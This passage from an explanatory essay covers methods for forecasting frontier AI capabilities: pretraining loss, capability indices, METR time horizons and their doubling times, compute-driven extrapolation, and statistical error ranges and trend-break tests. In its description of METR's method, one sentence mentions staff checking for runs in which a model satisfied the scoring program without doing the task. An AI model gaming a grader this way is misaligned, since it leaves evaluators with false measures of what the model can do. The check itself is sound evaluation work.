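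Outsiders who want to forecast a leading company's next model rarely have a series of small models trained with the same recipe. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods they could use instead, testing each on past models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating from head-to-head comparisons, and converted it into the score. The extra step lets a forecaster combine evidence from many companies and tests, but it also adds error. When small models from the same recipe are available, predicting the score directly can work better.

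### How reinforcement learning separates ability from loss

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning (RL) begins, so it can't register what a model learns from RL. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this as a reason not to rely on loss alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses that OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

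| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI gave o1 and o3 large amounts of RL, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only ten points higher. Ranking the four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, but it came third. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and they scored 130, 133 and 140.

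Part of the gain comes from longer answers. GPT-4o replies immediately, while o1 and o3 first write out a long chain of reasoning, which RL trained them to use well. Each answer takes more compute, so forecasters should state how much compute such a model may use per answer when they predict what it can do.

Between 2023 and late 2025, most of OpenAI's progress came from work done after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between those models, which may distort the comparison between GPT-4 and later models. The change came with GPT-4o, so it doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

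Loss is still informative when combined with a model's release date. Ivanov used the base model's loss and the release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, and the two together accounted for 90% of the variation. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web pages. A forecaster could therefore convert the expected fall in loss into ECI points and add about seven points a year for everything that happens after pretraining. This rule is rough because it rests on 18 months of data and the leading companies' closed models may behave differently.

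RL may also have changed the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models caused the 2024 change and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Both speedups may have been the same one-time gain, which each company got when it adopted large-scale RL. If so, a forecaster shouldn't expect the pace to double again every year or two.

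Much less is known about how RL scales than about pretraining. The largest public study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri and colleagues (2025), who used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They found that the share of unseen mathematics problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

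*R*₀ is the share the model solves before RL, *A* is the ceiling it approaches, and *C* is the compute used for RL. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. (*A* and *B* have different meanings here from those in the loss formula.)

Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1. At *C*_mid it solves 40%. Ten times as much compute takes it to 56%, and another factor of ten adds only about three points. At a tenth of *C*_mid it solves only 24%, which would also be consistent with many other ceilings. A developer therefore can't predict the curve until well into a run. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours to predict the second half accurately. They extrapolated by a factor of two in compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a factor of ten thousand.

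Some changes to the method, such as larger batches of problems, slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling, so the method that looks best in a short test may do worse in a long run. The ceiling is also specific to one model, method and set of problems. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), and a company that keeps adding new ones can make progress long after any single curve has flattened. Forecasting that progress would require knowing how quickly companies can build useful environments and how much of what a model learns in one carries over to other work, and no published scaling law covers either.

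### How researchers build a capability index

A single benchmark can track progress only for a while. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and the test is no longer useful for comparing the best models.

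The ECI links many such tests into one scale, with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on test } b = \sigma\big(a_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the test's difficulty, *a*_b is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the hinting formula. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from a large table of results.

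For example, if *a*_b is 1 for two tests and a model scores 73% on one and 27% on the other, its capability is one unit above the difficulty of the easier test and one unit below that of the harder test. The tests are therefore two units apart, and Epoch AI can use that distance to compare a model scored only on the easier test with one scored only on the harder test. The calculation works even when many scores are missing, as long as enough models have scores on overlapping sets of tests.

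The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 now only because Epoch AI changed the units. Anthropic's version, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, adds internal tests to public ones, so the scores in the table above aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's. METR's time horizon also uses an S-shaped curve, but its scale is in hours.

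A single score can hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Someone forecasting when an automated coder will arrive would want the software score.

### Where abilities fall on the loss scale

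Equal steps in the loss or in an index don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. In the ECI, the S-shaped curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a test as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. Epoch AI adopted that curve by convention, and another might fit the results about as well while spacing the models differently. People also design new tests to distinguish between current models, so the scale depends partly on which tests they write. The loss has a precise mathematical meaning, but a fall of 0.08, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, won't necessarily bring the same gain in ability when the loss is already lower.

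This makes it risky to say that capability is growing exponentially or that progress has doubled. The ECI has risen in roughly straight lines while time horizons grew exponentially, even though the two trends include many of the same models. It is safer to say which models are more capable than to say by how much.

Many forecasts require only the order of models' scores. If every model with an ECI above 150 passes a certain exam, a forecaster can estimate when cheaper or open-weight models will reach 150 without knowing whether the step from 140 to 150 was larger than the step from 130 to 140. But this works only when some model has already passed the exam.

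In November 2026 Pachocki linked levels of loss to particular abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Yudkowsky responded, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

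The best reply is that people have predicted some new abilities. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on programming problems before it finished training the model, and van Adrichem and colleagues can now forecast results on some tests where small models score almost nothing. Kaplan also considers loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. In all of these cases, though, someone had already written the test and knew the answers. Yudkowsky is right about the abilities whose arrival people most wanted to predict. Nobody in 2023 could have said that AI would start making important discoveries in mathematics at a loss of 0.76, or how much RL it would also need.

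Pachocki has since made a forecast of this kind, expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the rate before 2026, or five to six months at the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026. The forecast doesn't specify the capabilities, so it will be hard to tell whether it was right.

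## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Most people find a forecast in hours of human work easier to interpret than one in loss or index points. METR's time horizons are measured in hours of human work, and its chart of them is probably the best-known trend line in AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

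METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, along with software that lets it use a computer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce. Staff also check for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped function from the previous section, to the model's successes and failures:

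$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(k(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the curve gives 50%.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, where the expression in brackets equals 1.39. If *k* is 0.6, for example, a task at that horizon is 2.3 halvings shorter than *h*, or about a fifth as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of less than four minutes. METR doesn't report the 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

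Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line through the models that were the best when they came out. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also have much better or worse than an even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

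METR times people who are new to each task, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the project would often be faster. A task counts as long only if it is a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 of the models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals where available:

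| Models released | Original tasks | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row uses the original estimates for the oldest models in both columns.)

Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. The estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A doubling time therefore measures progress on a particular set of tasks, and forecasters should be careful when comparing doubling times from different sets.

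By early 2026, the best models could do nearly all of the tasks. The larger set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the length of the rest. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR therefore added tasks that take people far longer, including some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on both the old and new task sets. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. The agreement between the two sets is reassuring, since the January change had shifted the slope noticeably.

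People who knew these data well have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments for very fast progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen, but only from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025.

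In January 2026, Cotra made a forecast for the end of the year that she soon called too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, which she raised to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected by December. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given her a forecast of just over 60 hours.

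### What happens if the human times are wrong

METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

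The slope is more reliable because many errors affect all the models equally. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also twice as long. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up and keeps its slope.

One such error arises because METR uses only successful attempts to time tasks, so a person who gives up after ten hours has no effect on a task's official length. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR, however, believes its times are too long, because an expert doing similar work in an ordinary job would know more about the project. Whether the horizons are too short or too long therefore depends partly on which people the forecaster wants to compare AI with.

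An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. For example, the times for five-minute tasks might be right, but the people who did the eight-hour tasks might have been so good that a typical professional would need 16 hours. Models that progressed from the five-minute tasks to the longer ones would then have made 7.6 doublings instead of 6.6 in the same period, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter.

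The wait for a particular time horizon is

$$\text{wait} = d \times \log_2\frac{h_{\text{target}}}{h_{\text{now}}}$$

where *d* is the doubling time. This makes it possible to compare the effects of an error in the slope and an error in the level:

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for six doublings, or 64 times the current horizon | 42 months | 21.6 months |
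| Effect of a 2.3-fold error in the current horizon | About 8 months | About 4 months |
| Difference between the two ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 months | 13 months |

The choice between the two doubling times moves the forecast date by more than 20 months, while a 2.3-fold error in the current horizon moves it by 8 months at most. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it estimating the doubling time, unless the target is only one or two doublings away, in which case the current horizon matters about as much.

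Another problem with the unit is that increasing task length by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

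Models passed through the easy range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the growth in those years probably required less improvement than the chart suggests, but the easy range can't explain the fast growth since then. The horizon grew from one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in about a year, doubling every three months or slightly more. Even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would have been less than five months.

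### If growth in compute slows

The forecasts so far extend the trend line without accounting for its cause. Whitfill and colleagues, who wrote before the recent speedup, argue that time horizons grow quickly because compute does, so slower compute growth would slow horizon growth.

They assume that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *C*. Horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the research equation, this implies that the horizon is a power of effective compute:

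$$Y \propto (AC)^{\gamma}$$

The growth rates, measured in logarithms, are then related by

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

If experimental compute is the only research effort that counts, the research equation makes efficiency grow λ/β times as fast as that compute does. If a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, both grow at the same rate *g*, and

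$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Everything multiplying *g* is constant, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. These rates are logarithmic, so half of a fourfold annual growth rate is twofold. If compute's growth rate halved, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14 months.

The argument depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training recipe is nearly fixed. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

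The researchers measured some horizons directly on METR's tasks and inferred others from ordinary benchmarks. Across roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after they allowed for different starting levels. This rose to 95% when they corrected for Meta's use of the same text to train every size of Llama, which uses compute inefficiently for some sizes. The largest models still levelled off slightly. The test covered only two model families, so it gives the theory modest support, and other theories in which γ is constant would pass the same test.

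Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own spending, under which compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown in growth delays later milestones more, because more of the growth they need comes after it. Suppose the doubling time rises from seven months to 14. A milestone two doublings away at that point arrives 14 months late, while one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

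The 2029 and 2033 dates already look too late. A working month is about 160 hours, 3.7 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Horizons would reach that length in spring 2028 at the old rate and spring 2027 at the new one. Compute growth can't explain why horizons now double almost twice as fast, because the leading companies' compute has not been growing twice as fast. Either a given increase in effective compute now lengthens horizons more than it used to, or efficiency has risen faster than the theory predicts.

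Forecasters can still use the theory to estimate the effect of a slowdown, as long as they start from the current rate. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halved, the 3.6-month doubling time would rise to about seven months.

If a model counts only experimental compute, extra researchers, human or AI, can't speed up progress, so the model also excludes feedback from AI doing research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model applies only while compute is approximately what limits progress. Their version with human researchers gives the same result if growth in the workforce and growth in compute slow together. That is plausible for human staff, since the same budget pays for both, but a company could keep adding AI researchers after it stopped hiring people.

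### Other explanations for the straight line

Steady growth in horizons could also come from falling error rates. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is 1%, the AI has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5%, it has an even chance of completing about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the AI can do, so raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length, just as raising it from 98% to 99% does.

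Random mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though. Over six runs of each two-hour task, GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5 evidently lacked skills that particular tasks required, so newer models must have extended the horizon partly by gaining such skills. The average over a couple of hundred tasks can still rise smoothly if different skills arrive at different times, as they do when a model's loss falls.

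A third possibility is that models have become better at using long answers. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, describes a research note that three METR staff members published on 5 December 2026. They wanted to explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling much faster in 2026 while the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index showed no similar break. According to the article, they suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

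If compute drives the trend, data centre construction should give some warning of a slowdown. If the trend instead depends on models using longer answers well, it could slow when those gains run out, even if compute keeps growing.

The curve alone can't show when progress will slow. METR found that an exponential fitted the task lengths of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because the data showed no sign of slowing yet, so tiny changes in the data would produce completely different ceilings.

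### The cost of longer tasks

A time horizon doesn't account for the cost of running the model. METR limits how much text a model may produce but checks that the limit is high enough not to hold the model back, so the result shows what the model can do with an ample budget. If longer tasks need disproportionately more computation, AI could become able to do them before anyone is willing to pay for it.

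Suppose an AI can do a task at the limit of its horizon for 5% of what a person would charge, and that each time the horizon doubles, the person's charge for a task at the limit doubles but the AI's cost triples. After six doublings, the AI would cost 57% as much as the person, and after eight it would cost 28% more. Its horizon would still be growing, but employers would have little reason to give it the longest tasks. Cheaper computation would offset some or all of the increase in the AI's cost.

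Failed attempts add to the cost. At a 50% success rate, a buyer pays for an average of two attempts per success, and someone has to check which attempts worked. Paying for more attempts helps only when results vary between attempts at the same task, so it would not have helped GPT-5 on the tasks it failed every time.

A forecast of when people will use AI for month-long projects should set a required success rate and a maximum price, such as half of what a person would charge. The maximum price can be much higher in forecasts of what AI could do in an emergency or for a government with a huge budget.

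### Work that requires judgment

METR's original tasks have clear goals and results that a program can score, so they are the kind of work that suits reinforcement learning best. It's much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because the results may take a year to arrive and experts may still disagree about them.

METR's November update included some tasks of the second kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged that none would be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had earlier found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of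 relying on an automatic score.

Tests on real work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons using data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores and compared them with the length of real research tasks the same models could complete. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimated benchmark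 horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes.

If real-work horizons grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicted, and if that continued, the delay would keep growing. However, four months is a short period, and these figures depend on a conversion from index scores and on the companies' own estimates of task length.

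Critics of the comparison have also suggested that some of the tasks the companies' staff gave to AI were impossible, which could greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve used earlier (*k* = 0.6), this alone would reduce the measured horizon to a fifth of its length. If 20% were impossible, the model would have to complete all the rest. A fivefold effect would explain a large part of the gap, but the benchmark horizon would still be more than six times as long as the one measured on the staff's tasks.

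The gap therefore affects some forecasts much more than others. For software tasks that a program can check, METR's current slope is a reasonable starting point. For a job that mixes such tasks with less tidy ones, a forecaster could add a delay of a year or two and extend the late end of the range. Neither method gives a date for when AI will be good at choosing research directions, because METR's first results on judgment measure only current ability, without a rate of improvement.

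## Setting the error range and testing for a change of slope

If time horizons double every 3.6 months instead of every seven, distant milestones arrive years sooner. A forecaster therefore has to judge how far to trust a slope and when to replace it with a newer one. Only a few years of AI data are available for either judgment, but many older technologies have decades of data.

### How the error grows with distance

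Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They describe progress as a random walk with drift:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of performance (or of cost, which only reverses the sign), μ is the average yearly change, and *n* is the year's surprise, with a standard deviation of σ. Surprises are permanent in this model, so if a manufacturer finds a cheaper process this year, next year's progress starts from the lower cost. Someone who fits an ordinary trend line and treats deviations as scatter assumes instead that a technology ahead of the line will soon return to it, which makes distant forecasts seem more certain than they are.

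The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. Each change contains a surprise with variance σ², so the average has a variance of σ²/*m*. Extending the estimated rate for τ years multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ², which gives σ²τ²/*m*. Meanwhile τ new surprises accumulate. They are independent, so their variances add up to σ²τ. Past surprises are also independent of future ones, and the total variance of the forecast error is

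$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. With six years of data, most of the error in a ten-year forecast comes from not knowing the slope.

| Years ahead | Standard error from six yearly changes | The same, with correlated surprises | From the last two changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1σ | 1.1σ | 1.2σ |
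| 5 | 3.0σ | 3.9σ | 4.2σ |
| 10 | 5.2σ | 6.8σ | 7.7σ |

Suppose a measure of AI progress has tripled each year on average for six years, and that in a typical year it grew between 2.2-fold and fourfold. In natural logarithms, μ is 1.1 and σ is 0.3. The standard error of a forecast five years ahead is 0.91, or a factor of 2.5 in either direction. Dividing 0.91 by μ converts the error to about ten months.

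That interval is still too narrow, because σ is estimated from only six numbers. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the usual bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails when data are scarce. With six changes, an 80% interval extends 1.48 standard errors each way instead of 1.28, and a 95% interval 2.57 instead of 1.96. In the example, the 80% interval for the date becomes 15 months each way. With only three changes, the expected squared error is infinite, so in practice a forecaster with such a short record has to take σ from other technologies.

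Having more models per year hardly improves the estimate of the slope, μ. In a random walk, the average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel out. Thirty models released over two years give a good estimate of σ but only two years of evidence about μ.

### What happened when they tried it on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. At each year, they estimated the slope and σ from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what had happened. The errors grew the further ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

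The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years. In a second version of the model, a share θ of each year's surprise carries over into the next year's change. Let *V* stand for τ + τ²/*m*, the bracket in the first formula. If σ is still the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the variance becomes approximately

$$\sigma^2\left[V + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\,V - 1\right)\right]$$

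A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors well, and the third column of the table uses it. Including the correlation makes almost no difference to the interval after one year but widens it by about 30% after five. But when Farmer and Lafond measured θ directly in each technology's record, the weighted average was only 0.25. Part of the extra error may therefore come from changes of slope, which happened in several of the records and which the model doesn't describe separately.

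They also found that faster-improving technologies improved less steadily, with σ typically around three quarters of the yearly improvement. If that ratio holds, the standard error of a date five years away is about 2.3 years, whether the technology improves by 5% a year or by 50%. In the AI example above, σ was only about a quarter of μ. A forecaster who finds a trend this smooth in six years of data should consider that it may have been unusually smooth by chance.

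Forecasts are uncertain even when they are based on long records. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year for 33 years, yet the method still gave a 5% chance that they would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

A second extrapolation is a limited check on the first, because both can be wrong in the same way. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, so forecasts based on it extrapolate from production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the errors of these forecasts nearly always had the same sign as those of the time trend, and a similar size. AI forecasts based on compute and those based on time probably also share errors, because compute has grown so steadily over time.

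A lasting change in slope causes more error than any of this. In the AI example, if growth in logarithms halved immediately, performance after five years would be 16 times lower than the forecast, a gap of three standard errors. A slowdown also delays a milestone by more than an equivalent speedup brings it forward. Suppose a milestone is five years away and the rate changes after one year. The milestone arrives after three years if the rate doubles and after nine if it halves. A realistic interval for the date therefore usually extends further on the late side.

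Dropping the older data means losing most of a short record, so it takes good evidence that the slope has changed to justify it. The last column of the table shows that the standard error five years ahead is 4.2σ with two years of data, compared with 3.0σ with six. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts kept improving as they used longer histories, up to the 16 years they could test properly.

### How to test for a trend break

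A line with a bend in it always fits the past at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone proves nothing. A common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each number the forecaster had to estimate:

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k \ln n$$

RSS is the sum of the squared errors, *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of estimated quantities. A lower score is better. A straight line has two estimated quantities, a level and a slope. A line with one bend has four, because it adds a second slope and the date of the bend. With 13 data points, the bend has to reduce the sum of the squared errors by about a third to be worth including.

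Choosing the date after looking at the chart also makes a false alarm more likely. A standard test has a 5% chance of finding a break at a given date when there is none. Someone who tried ten dates would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

The forecaster can correct for this by simulating thousands of histories in which the slope never changes, finding the best-looking break in each, and counting how often that break looks at least as good as the one in the real data. The simulated histories need the same kind of noise as the real data. A random walk often wanders in ways that resemble a change of slope, so a break that would be very rare under independent scatter may be common under a random walk.

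The most convincing evidence for a change of slope comes from data that didn't exist when someone first proposed the change. In its original report, METR suggested that time horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate rested on six models. Newer models could have returned to the earlier trend, but METR's next update, which included them and more tasks, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months.

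### The 2024 speed-up in four measures

Epoch AI used held-out data more systematically in an April 2026 study of four capability measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the training data and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To see whether the best curve depended on a single model, they also left out one data point at a time and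 ranked the curves again.

They also varied which models counted. A company that releases more often will set more records, each by a smaller margin, and this can affect the fit even if progress hasn't changed. So in one version, they drew a line between successive records and used its value for every day.

On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines rather than a single one. One line covered reasoning models and the other covered the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data show that progress sped up but not whether it moved once to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating. Those two possibilities lead to similar forecasts over six months but very different ones over five years.

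On WeirdML, a single line did best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no other tools, and companies haven't focused on these conditions in their recent reinforcement learning (RL). Or the test may have missed a break, since WeirdML has results for only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

The agreement of the other three measures is also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The faster slope is well supported for that kind of task, but the WeirdML result is a reason not to assume it holds elsewhere.

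Combining companies can also mislead, because the scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models began rising faster at different times. Many people attributed Anthropic's later speedup to AI agents helping with the programming. nostalgebraist objects that if RL had doubled the pace once and coding agents had doubled it again, the best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before, and they aren't. A forecaster who fits a line only to record-holding models may mistake a change of leader for a change in the industry's pace, so forecasters should look at each company's models separately.

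### The bend in pretraining loss in 2026

The newest suspected break, in OpenAI's pretraining loss, is much larger. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to the published losses. The slope is 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after, so the second line is 7.1 times as steep. That ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll.

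Even a straight line would have been surprising. Under a scaling law, steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss by less each year, so the curve should have been flattening.

The slope before 2026 is an average over two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out about a year later, and then hardly changed for almost three years. In that first year, loss was already falling half as fast as it did in 2026. The long flat stretch stands out in the record as much as the steep fall that ended it.

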